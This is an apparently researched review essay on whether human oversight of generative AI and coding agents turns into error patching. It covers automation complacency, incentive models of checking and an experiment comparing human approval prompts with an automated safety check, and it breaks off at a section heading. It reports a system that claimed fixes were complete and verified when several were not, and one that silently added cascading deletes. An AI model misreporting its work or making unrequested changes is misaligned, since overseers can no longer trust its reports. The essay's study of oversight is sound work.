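# Does human oversight of capable generative AI turn into error patching?

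## What the question asks

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code, images and other material from a person's instructions, and someone usually has to check the output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use "human oversight" for the ways people monitor, check, interrupt or overrule an automated system. They note that with generative systems, much of this work falls to the user, who both wants the result and has to check it. They worry that long use weakens the abilities that checking requires. A related worry is that, as the systems improve, people stop deciding what should be made and spend their effort fixing errors in the output. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) interprets the research in nearly the opposite way, arguing that people delegate the execution and move up to defining goals, judging outcomes and stepping in when necessary.

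Both sides of this question can cite *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 19 programming students had 60 minutes to build a web application that let a user set a monthly budget, divide it into categories, enter expenses and compare spending with the plan. They used Replit, an online service that writes programs from plain-language descriptions. A student types a request, approves the plan that the system proposes, and gets a working preview to test. The students then reported faults, as in this prompt: "The buttons appear but they don't work at all." Of their 377 prompts, 230 (61%) asked for a bug to be fixed, 116 asked for a change to a feature that already worked, and 3 asked for ideas.

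Those were students using a 2025 tool at the very start of a project, when things break most. But the same pattern appears elsewhere. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of writing on "vibe coding" (building software by prompting, with little reading of the code), found a loop of prompting, running and patching in 57% of its sources on working methods. That figure is a share of sources, not of working time. At its simplest, the loop can take hardly any thought. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of recorded sessions, describes a programmer who copied error messages from the browser into the chat with the words "Please fix it".

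A generative system produces new material, whereas older kinds of AI mostly produced a score or a label. An agent is a generative model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as editing files and running commands, to carry out a task. Before generative AI, people already instructed and monitored machines that did the work, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. A session log records what the user wrote and what the system did during one piece of work. The logs in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), collected from open-source programmers, contain the prompts, the replies and the agent's actions, down to single file edits.

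Goal setting is human input that specifies what to make, why, and what counts as done. A student who asks for a graph of spending is setting a goal. Error patching is human input that identifies or fixes a defect in an output without changing the goal. The complaint about the dead buttons is a clear example.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) sorts the decisions in a session, whoever makes them, into planning decisions (what to do, by which approach, and when the work is finished) and execution decisions (such as which file to change or which command to run). It attributes most of the planning to users and most of the execution to agents. These categories don't correspond exactly to goal setting and patching. A student who approves Replit's proposed plan has accepted planning decisions without writing a goal. Execution decisions can also have large effects.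 In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, Mancas and Mancas (2026) had Google's system build an application for managing school trips. They found that, without being asked and without telling them, it had linked the tables so that deleting a record also deletes everything that depends on it. Removing one county could delete hundreds of rows in seven other tables.

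### Three claims in one question

The idea that oversight turns into error patching combines claims about what oversight consists of, how effective it is and what its goals are. Each claim needs different evidence.

The composition claim is that a growing share of human input goes to patching as systems become more capable. The 61% in the Replit study is not evidence of growth, because it is one figure from one tool at one time. A rise in the patching share as similar people did similar work with successive systems would support the claim, and a flat or falling share would count against it. Counting messages can make patching look larger than counting minutes would, because a first prompt that took ten minutes of thought counts as one message, while ten curt complaints count as ten.

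The effectiveness claim is that people catch a smaller fraction of the defects. The raw count would not test this, because it would drop anyway as a better system made fewer mistakes. Measuring the fraction requires knowing how many defects there were, so researchers usually plant them. The claim is supported if the fraction falls when the system is more reliable or its output is longer, and weakened if it does not. Session records can at best hint at the fraction. The students in Geng and colleagues' study tried out the preview 1,164 times, counting page reloads, but used unusual or invalid inputs, such as negative numbers or empty fields, only 26 times. They therefore had little chance of finding defects that only such inputs would reveal. Carelessness could explain this, but the basic functions also kept breaking, so many students may never have got as far as testing unusual inputs.

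The goals claim is that people no longer set the goals. It would gain support if people adopted the system's proposed aims or standards without weighing them, or could not say what would count as finished work. Evidence against it would be people introducing aims the system never suggested, or rejecting working output because it doesn't serve their goals.

Measuring this requires a definition of a goal, and *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable one. It defines a goal as a desired outcome and a set of separately checkable requirements. For example, the outcome might be a day's itinerary for Manhattan, with a rest stop after lunch as one requirement. In 638 logs of people working with chatbots, mostly from around the GPT-4o and Gemini 2 generation, people did between 75% and 89% of the goal shaping, depending on the kind of task. The models contributed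 more as the goal became more specific. A person can therefore keep control of the outcome but lose control of many of the requirements, so anyone who claims that people are losing their goals should say which of the two they mean.

The claims don't have to be true together. A demanding editor may spend nearly every working hour on corrections, yet miss very little and never lose sight of what the book is for. Someone who accepts whatever an agent proposes does no patching, and so scores very well on the composition measure but extremely badly on the other two.

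### When a correction is also a goal

Mancas and Mancas spent more than 56 hours testing their school-trips application and writing up what they found, while the system worked for 3 hours and 19 minutes. Their first list of findings is mixed, even though the difference in hours looks like an extreme case of patching. The list contains thirteen general rules for any database application, ten requests for enhancements and a long section headed "Bugs", in which eleven items are requests for records or menus to appear in a particular order. A badly sorted list is a defect if somebody had asked for the order, but otherwise the complaint is a new requirement.

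One of their bug reports began as a complaint about a form and became a rule about which records are valid. The form for pupils accepted any birth date, including dates in the future. They asked for a repair, but the next version still accepted any date, so their second report added the rule that nobody may have lived less than one day or more than 140 years.

People often seem to find out what they want this way. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs and saw what they named "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade outputs but grading helps them work out the criteria. Some went back and changed grades they had already given. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied nearly 75,000 messages from programmers and saw what they call progressive specification,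 in which people refine the output over many messages instead of stating the whole task first. Kim and colleagues examined by hand a small sample of requirements that users had written under some influence from the model. In 60% of them, something the model had produced made the user see what else was needed.

A correction of this kind can reveal a goal the person already had or help form a new one. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) uses *G*₀ for the target that a person states at the outset and *G*ₜ for the target that the person endorses after a long exchange. If the person wanted *G*ₜ all along without saying so, the correction counts as late goal setting. But the exchange may have helped to form *G*ₜ, so that a different first draft would have led the person to want something else. The two cases look the same in a log, but the system helps choose the goal only in the second.

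People who label logs differ on which user messages count as corrections. The usual category is pushback, a user message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure in what the agent did. Baumann and colleagues also count messages that supply missing information. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) excludes information that the agent could not have had, but includes messages in which the person changes what the agent should work on because of what it did. Those messages plainly set goals, so a pushback rate is not a patching rate. Baumann and colleagues' classification of whole sessions comes closer to measuring patching, because it separates users who keep correcting how the agent works towards a stable goal from those who change the goal midway. But some corrections of how the agent works will still express standards that the person had never put into words. A stricter test would call a correction patching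 only if the person could have named the violated goal before seeing the output. That test can rarely be applied to logs, so counts of patching based on them are probably too high.

### Why better systems need not mean more patching

It is tempting to reason that a system which does more of the work leaves people only the repairs. A little arithmetic shows that this does not follow. Suppose a person spends *g* minutes setting the goal, the system then takes *n* steps, a fraction *p* of the steps go wrong, and each fix costs the person *r* minutes. Patching takes *npr* minutes, and its share of the person's time is

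*npr* / (*g* + *npr*)

The numbers below are invented, with *g* = 10 minutes and *r* = 5 minutes throughout.

| Invented case | Steps | Error rate | Minutes of patching | Share of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system, short task | 20 | 10% | 10 | 50% |
| Better system, long task | 200 | 2% | 20 | 67% |
| Better still, same long task | 200 | 0.5% | 5 | 33% |

If *g* and *r* are fixed, the share depends on *np*, the expected number of errors. It rises if people lengthen tasks faster than the error rate falls, and shrinks if they lengthen them more slowly. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine whether the share rises or shrinks.

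The share of patching also depends heavily on the assumption that *g* stays fixed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models human effort as the sum of specifying, verifying, correcting and breaking the task into pieces, all of which grow in proportion to the length of the task. Specification grows because some fraction of the decisions are novel, meaning that the agent cannot guess what the person wants. If goal setting in the example takes half a minute per step, the 200-step task needs 100 minutes of it, and at a 2% error rate the share of patching is 17% instead of 67%. That share no longer depends on the length of the task.

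Liang's own simulation settings support the same conclusion. They imply that correction takes up about 58% of human effort if an agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right. If the agent gets 99% and 70% right and repairs most of its own mistakes, the share is about 11%. These settings are also assumptions, so the results don't measure what happens in offices.

The formula assumes that somebody notices every error. The 200 steps at a 2% error rate contain four errors. If the person notices only one, patching takes 5 minutes and its share is 33%, the same as for the much better system in the last row. A falling share of patching in a log could therefore result from better systems or from people no longer looking for errors.

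### What makes oversight meaningful

Somebody who only patches errors is still overseeing the system in some sense. To judge whether the oversight is worth having, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from its purpose, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms in this context (the EU's AI Act requires the former) and hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions:

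- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is what they call a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which risks there are and what an intervention would change.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone whose job is so dull that the mind cannot help wandering lacks it.
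- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do what the role is for.

All four come in degrees, and how much of each is needed depends on the stakes. A budget application for one student needs less than a system that ranks university applicants.

Epistemic access is the condition that someone who only patches errors is most likely to lack. They learn about the system from its visible failures, and learn nothing from a defect that produces no error message. In the Replit study, only 7% of the students' recorded actions involved code or logs. The dangerous deletion rule in the school-trips application caused no visible fault in the first rounds of testing. One of the two testers, a computer engineer, found it while examining the exported database script.

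The patcher usually has causal power, but it may extend only to the symptom. They can get a button repaired, but nothing may prompt them to question the plan behind it, or they may step in after the agent has done something that nobody can undo. Some of the power can also be illusory. Google's system reported that all the requested corrections were complete and verified when several were not, and a user who didn't retest would have believed the problems were fixed. Losing one condition may also weaken another. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in a drone oversight experiment that participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash, and also felt less knowledgeable. These are self-reports, so they do not show that the participants knew less.

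An overseer's self-control suffers when checking is monotonous and almost never finds an error, as happens when a system becomes more reliable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore treats a stimulating task and some autonomy as requirements of the overseer's job.

The overseer's intentions are a difficulty because the overseer is also the user. A user who wants a finished program by tonight has a reason to stop looking for faults. Mancas and Mancas found a misleadingly named menu that they had never asked for and thought could be removed, but they left it in because colleagues were waiting for the application. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a personnel manager who has to hire the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them.

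The four conditions concern risk, however, and have little to do with who chose the goals. A person could meet all four and catch every dangerous fault, even if the system had set the product's purpose and standards.

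## Research on supervising automation before generative AI

For decades before generative AI, engineers and psychologists studied how people supervise machines. Most of those machines ran factories, power plants and aircraft, where the goal, such as keeping a temperature in range or an aircraft on course, was rarely in doubt. The research therefore covers what supervisors do and how many failures they miss much better than it covers whether people lose control of the goals.

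### The supervisor's five functions

Supervisory control resembles managing staff. The supervisor gives directives, and the machine works out the detailed actions and returns a summary. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, a short digest of work by Thomas Sheridan, lists five functions in the order a supervisor performs them. The examples in the table describe a hypothetical student building the budget application from the Replit study.

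| Function | What the supervisor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides what the machine should achieve, and roughly how | Decides that spending needs categories |
| Teach | Turns the plan into instructions | Writes the first prompt |
| Monitor | Watches whether the work goes as planned | Clicks through the preview |
| Intervene | Steps in when it does not | Reports a dead button |
| Learn | Uses the experience next time | Words the next request differently |

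Supervisors set goals mostly when planning, and also when teaching if their instructions state what counts as finished. Error patching is monitoring and intervening without changing the goal. If the student looks at the preview and decides the application should track savings instead, the intervention has led the student back to planning.

In a text for the HFES, the professional society for human factors research, Sheridan lists six supervisory functions, with "programming" in place of teaching and diagnosis as a separate step before intervening. An operator with a leaking pipe has to find the leak before closing a valve, but the programmer who pasted error messages into a chat with the words "Please fix it" left the diagnosis to the system. Patching a generated program can therefore involve less thought than a repair in an old plant did.

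In Sheridan's terms, the composition claim is that people come to plan and teach less, and to monitor and intervene more. His list doesn't imply this shift, since a supervisor who gives a dependable machine one long job after another might spend most of the day planning. The argument for expecting the shift comes from a paper about industrial control rooms.

### The job that automation leaves behind

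Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that a designer who considers human operators unreliable will try to replace them with automation, but can automate only the tasks the designer knows how to specify. The operators keep the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody chose to suit human abilities. The designer's own mistakes also become a major source of trouble in the plant.

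After automation, the operator's remaining tasks are to monitor the system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation makes both tasks harder than they look.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to recover the process, so Bainbridge argues that automatic systems should fail obviously.

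A more fundamental problem than boredom is that management asks operators to judge the work of a computer it installed because the computer does the job better than they do. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can at best judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is hard to see why human judgment should be good enough for that if it was too poor to make the decisions.

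Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot and make the output swing around the target. After years of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, so they ought to be more skilled than average. Knowledge of the process also fades, and classroom teaching does not replace it, because people acquire it by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

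Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator responding to an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the most spending on training. Bainbridge suggests some hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that is unrealistic. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for those faults must teach general problem-solving strategies. Plants with frequent alarms have less need for these measures because their operators get practice at work.

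Some parts of this argument apply to generative AI better than others. The half-hour limit concerns people watching a display and waiting for something to happen. Someone reading a generated report can stop, reread it and return to it later, and Bainbridge acknowledges at the end of the paper that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The problems to worry about with generative systems are the loss of practice and the difficulty of checking a system that makes better decisions than its supervisor, because neither depends on time pressure.

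*The Institutional Window* (2026) turns the loss of practice into a formula. Suppose a worker deals actively with a share *h* of the cases and leaves the rest to an AI system that fails at rate π. Skill grows at rate φ through the failures that the worker deals with and fades at rate γ on the cases left to the machine. Skill then holds steady only if φπ*h* is at least γ(1 − *h*), which means that

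*h* ≥ γ / (φπ + γ)

With invented values of φ = 1 and γ = 0.1, the worker has to stay engaged in 50% of cases if the system fails 10% of the time, and in 83% if it fails 2% of the time. With the model's own settings for radiologists, the share is above 90%.

The formula assumes that people learn only from failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers the case where checking a correct output teaches a fraction κ as much as dealing with a failure, and correctly finds that the required share still rises with reliability for every κ below 1. But the rise can be tiny. In the invented example, with κ at 0.5, the required share rises only from 15% to 16%. Whether rare failures leave people with too little practice depends heavily on how much they learn from checking correct work, which the formula can't determine.

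*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, applies the same reasoning to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts without writing any. It raises the question of when the lawyer would lose the ability to recognize a strategic omission. This is a good question for law firms, but the article includes no measurements of lawyers that could answer it.

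### Complacency in the laboratory

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less well because it is usually right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

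The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with changing reliability.

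This result came from comparing steady reliability with changing reliability, so it does not show that people monitor worse as machines get better. Steady reliability, even if mediocre, may not give people the reason to keep checking that they have when reliability changes every ten minutes.

Parasuraman and colleagues also had people monitor the systems with no other task to do. People then detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability, so the failures were evidently easy to see. Most users of generative systems do have other work to attend to, since people usually delegate a task so they can get on with another one.

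Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that it appears when other tasks compete for attention, and that simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong advice from a decision aid or to overlook a problem because the aid raised no alert. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made automation-bias errors about 55% of the time, even though they could have checked the information that would have exposed the problem.

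Some experiments found no such effect. In an earlier one, published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, people watched a simulated air traffic display with a computer aid that detected possible conflicts between aircraft but occasionally missed one. The researchers did not find that people using the aid caught fewer of the missed conflicts than people working without it, although they had expected this.

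### Handing over more of the work

The experiments on complacency varied how reliably a system did the same job. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that instead varied how much of the job the system did.

It divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Hospital equipment, for instance, might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run the infusion pump. A system counted as more automated if it covered later stages or did more within a stage. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system by their degree of automation, ranked the results, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, and −1 that it always went with a lower one.

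| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

People performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse once it stopped working. The figures for workload and awareness are less reliable, and individual experiments found effects in both directions.

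The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments that compared a system that only informed people with one that chose actions for them. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers' explanation is that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is going on. A chatbot that explains an error message only informs the user, while an agent that edits files on its own both chooses the actions and carries them out.

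The −0.90 comes from at most six small experiments, and because the method kept only the rank order of the results, it doesn't show how much worse people did. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and none used training that exposes people to a first failure, which other work suggests can change how people use automation. A "breakdown" in these experiments meant that the automation stopped altogether and people had to do the task by hand. A generative system usually keeps running but produces a defective output, which the user can ask the same system to repair.

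More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use data of this kind to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than in degree. They would rather build knowledge by induction from complex settings. If they are right, the laboratory results are a good reason to look for the same trade-off in offices and software teams, but they don't provide an estimate of its size there.

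### Carelessness or sensible sampling

A missed failure doesn't show that the person monitoring was careless, or deserves to be blamed for "complacency", unless we know how often they should have looked. Someone with three tasks has to leave something unwatched, and it is reasonable to choose the thing that seldom fails. Even a conscientious person who checks a gauge once a minute will miss about half of the faults that last thirty seconds.

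*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides such a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and identifies the best one. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others did. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it less efficient.

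In the same model, the best strategy does not depend on how reliable the automation is, so the model does not support the usual defence of people who monitor automation, that they are right to look less at a source that seldom fails. On this evidence, the participants divided their attention badly at first and then learned to do it better, rather than growing careless.

The reason a failure was missed makes little difference to the person harmed, but it matters for the choice of remedy. Reminding people to stay alert might help against carelessness, but it won't do much for someone who has correctly decided that another task needs them more. Changing that person's behaviour requires changing how much time and effort checking takes, or what it achieves.

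### When a check is worth its cost

A small model makes this precise. Suppose an output contains an error with probability *p*, a check finds the error with probability *d*, an error that gets through costs the person *L*, and a check costs *c*. The expected benefit of a check is the chance that there is an error, times the chance of finding it, times the loss avoided. A person who weighs costs and benefits will check only if

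*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*

In an invented example, a check costs $2, an error costs $60, and the checker finds 80% of errors. The first two numbers could also be minutes.

| Error rate | Expected benefit of a check | Worth checking? | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.80 | Yes | 100 | 20 |
| 4% | 1.92 | No | 40 | 40 |
| 2% | 0.96 | No | 20 | 20 |

At an error rate of 10%, the person checks all 1,000 items, catches 80 errors and misses 20. At 2%, the person checks nothing and all 20 errors get through, so the finished work has as many errors as before even though the system is five times as reliable. Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 4.2%, so improving the system from 10% to 4% doubles the number of errors left in the finished work, from 20 to 40.

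The effectiveness claim holds fully here, since the share of errors caught falls from 80% to zero. But the person is still better off. When the error rate drops from 10% to 2%, they still lose 1,200 to errors but no longer spend 2,000 on checks. Checking all 1,000 outputs at the 2% rate would cost 2,000 and save only 960, so giving up the checks is the right decision if the person bears the whole loss.

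A person has too little incentive to check for errors when other people bear part of the cost. Suppose each error costs the person 60 and everybody else another 140. At the 2% error rate, a check is now worth 3.20 to all of them together, which is more than it costs, but still only 0.96 to the person who has to do it, so they will skip it. Sterz and colleagues include fitting intentions among the conditions for effective oversight, and here that condition fails even without laziness or bad faith.

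People can also be wrong about the error rate, *p*. In the example, somebody who believes it is 2% when it is really 10% stops checking and lets 100 errors through. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI system's capability affect their effort, and therefore how much they gain from a better system. The checker's success rate, *d*, can change too. If lack of practice cuts it from 80% to 30%, a check at the 10% error rate is worth only 1.80, which is too little to justify doing it. The loss of skill that worried Bainbridge would then make people check less often, in addition to making them miss more errors when they do check.

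### Paying people to stay vigilant

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at Wharton, studied what it would cost employers to pay people to stay vigilant. The pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as errors become rarer, a result the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises as a "human-AI contracting paradox". A rational employer may then put off adopting a more reliable system, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable one because it keeps people engaged.

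The small model supports the same conclusion. Checking is worthwhile at an error rate of 10% only if the checker loses at least 25 from an error, and at 2% only if the loss is at least 125. The minimum loss is inversely proportional to the error rate.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, a worker receives an AI system's answer and can either submit it unchanged or spend effort looking for a mistake. The employer can't observe the effort and pays according to whether the submitted answers are correct. With a fixed reward for each correct answer, effort raises the worker's pay only when the AI was wrong, so the reward needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong. Other rules based only on correctness, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy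 or random spot checks, can slow this growth, but for a risk-neutral worker the required pay still rises without limit as *p* falls, at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*.

The result assumes that pay can't fall below zero. An employer who could fine workers might keep the average wage down. But the fine for each missed error would still have to grow as errors became rarer, and few people would take a job in which one missed error costs a year's salary.

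As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately falsify the AI's answer in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus to workers who catch these planted errors. The incentive to check then depends on the share of planted errors and the size of the bonus, not on the AI's accuracy. In one simple case from their model, a worker catches 80% of errors if 5% of tasks contain a planted one and the bonus is 16 units, which makes the expected bonus 0.64 units per task. To achieve the same catch rate, a fixed reward per correct answer would have to be 8 units at a 10% error rate and 40 units at 2%.

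Bainbridge considered a similar scheme in 1983 and called it a mistake, because operators who meet artificial failures will stop trusting the system. This objection has less force for data labelling, the main application Yin and colleagues have in mind, because a worker can know about the planted errors and still rely on the rest of the output. They do raise the practical question of whether workers could tell planted errors from real ones. The scheme also needs an employer who knows the right answers to the planted tasks. A person building an application alone with an agent has no employer to plant errors and usually no list of right answers.

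Another solution is for the system to fail where people expect it to. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative advises organisations to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. In the example with a 2% error rate, suppose that 15 of the 20 errors fall in 100 outputs of a kind that the person can recognise. Checking one of those outputs is worth 7.20, far above its cost of 2. The person checks only those 100, catches 12 errors, and lets 8 through instead of 20. The system's average reliability is unchanged, so the gain comes entirely from knowing which outputs to check.

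The incentive account predicts that people will check an unreliable machine more than a reliable one. But it doesn't obviously explain why monitoring in the older experiments was worse when reliability was steady than when it kept changing. Explaining that probably requires some account of habit, or of how people form their estimate of *p*.

### From the control room to generative systems

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply this research to generative AI. It relied heavily on studies of programmers who used the first versions of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggested the next lines or blocks of code. The main parallel it drew was a shift "from production to evaluation". Users of generative AI went from writing to reviewing, much as operators had gone from controlling a process to watching it. Some programmers said that using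 Copilot felt like proofreading.

In one experiment that Simkute and colleagues describe, programmers using Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. They found debugging difficult because they had no intuition about where a bug might be. Someone who has written a program has a mental picture of it, just as a manual control-room operator had one of the plant. A reviewer has to build one from nothing, and the system can produce text faster than anyone can build the picture. Programmers coped by scanning the suggestions for familiar keywords and structures. Simkute and colleagues compare them with stock traders who moved from making trades to monitoring them, couldn't keep up, and fell back on a less detailed view in which they missed more.

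The productivity findings come from those early tools, and working with an agent that runs and tests its own code is different. Simkute and colleagues also note in a footnote that the shift from production to evaluation is relative, because writing a prompt is still a form of production. Users spent considerable time rewording prompts and narrowing requests until the system produced something useful. In Sheridan's terms, teaching grew along with monitoring. Counting all of this effort as "evaluation" would overstate the case for the composition claim.

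The paper has only scattered observations on the goals claim, but they are more interesting than anything in the cockpit research. Long suggestions pushed some programmers into writing code before they had settled on an overall design. Writers found that composing instructions for the system distracted them from their own argument or story. A designer working with a generative tool accepted a design they would never have made themselves because it was what the system had given them. The programmers and writers lost some of the time and attention that people use to form goals. The designer went further and let the system's output replace their own preference, as the goals claim predicts. None of these observations shows how common this behaviour is.

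Generative systems' outputs have no fixed standard of correctness, which is one of the differences from older machines that change what the research implies. In the 1993 simulation, the experimenters knew exactly when a malfunction had occurred, and a plant operator can display target values next to the readings. A generated essay or application has no such targets, apart from basics such as whether the program runs, until somebody decides what it should be like. Shankar and colleagues found that people often decide this by looking at outputs.

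The error rate *p* in the incentive model is then undefined until someone decides what counts as an error, and two people with different aims can assign different rates to the same outputs. Experiments on how well people catch AI agents' errors avoid this problem by using faults that everyone would call faults, so they measure *d* only for those faults.

The lack of a fixed standard also makes one of Bainbridge's ironies less severe. The operator could only judge whether the computer's decisions seemed "acceptable", an impossible task because the computer knew more about the process. Users of a generative system are better placed to judge questions of taste and purpose, because they decide what is acceptable, but they face the operator's problem when they have to judge whether code is secure or a legal citation exists. Evaluation can involve either kind of question, so a person who has moved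 from production to evaluation may still be working out the goals.

The other difference is that the supervisor of a generative system can restate the goal in words at any time, whereas a plant operator had to take over by hand when automation failed, with whatever skill remained. The user plans, teaches and intervenes in the same text box, and a message that starts as a complaint about one screen can end up giving the whole application a new purpose. The meta-analysis measured how people performed when they had to do the work themselves, which may be the wrong test for someone who can tell the system to try again.

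Under these conditions, lost practice is less of an obstacle to making a repair, but it still makes it harder to notice that one is needed. Anyone could have asked for a change to the dangerous deletion rule in the school-trips application, but a user who could not read the database script would not have known to ask.

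## Experiments on catching the errors of generative systems

In experiments with generative systems, people miss most of the errors that cause no visible failure, often while feeling sure of their work. The effectiveness claim predicts that they miss a larger fraction as systems improve. This is less clear, because few experimenters have varied the quality of the AI.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

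Coding agents can delete files or overwrite a database, so many use permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a single action before the agent takes it. In August 2026, Anthropic dropped these prompts as the default for most subscribers to Claude Code, its coding agent. The new default is "auto mode", in which a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

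Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with an experiment on 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment created only for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

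The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports in how many cases only one of the two blocked the command, and the other two figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

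A tester and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, compared with about 15% of those it caught. This is evidence against a common defence of keeping a person behind an automated check, which is that people notice what machines overlook.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline resembles the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found in their flight simulation. But part of it could come from differences between testers, since someone who approves every prompt immediately reaches the fiftieth sooner than someone who reads each one.

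The artificial workspace probably lowered the catch rate. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so *L*, the loss from a missed error in the checking model, was close to zero for them. Someone who knows the environment is disposable may even be right to approve a command that would be alarming on their own machine. But being evaluated also gave the testers a reason to take more care than usual, which could have raised the catch rate. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what developers catch on their own machines, although in real use they also approve nearly every prompt.

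Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The company also has an interest in the result. It sells the agent, wants it to run for hours without interruption, and advertises in the same article that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more code contributions. It had already argued in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that constant prompts lead people to stop paying attention. This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong. However, the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Judging auto mode fairly also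 requires knowing how many harmless commands it stops.

In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that it still missed 11%. Anthropic recommends that users personally review the agent's actions when making high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if people check much better when they know the stakes are high, which the experiment did not test.

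### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

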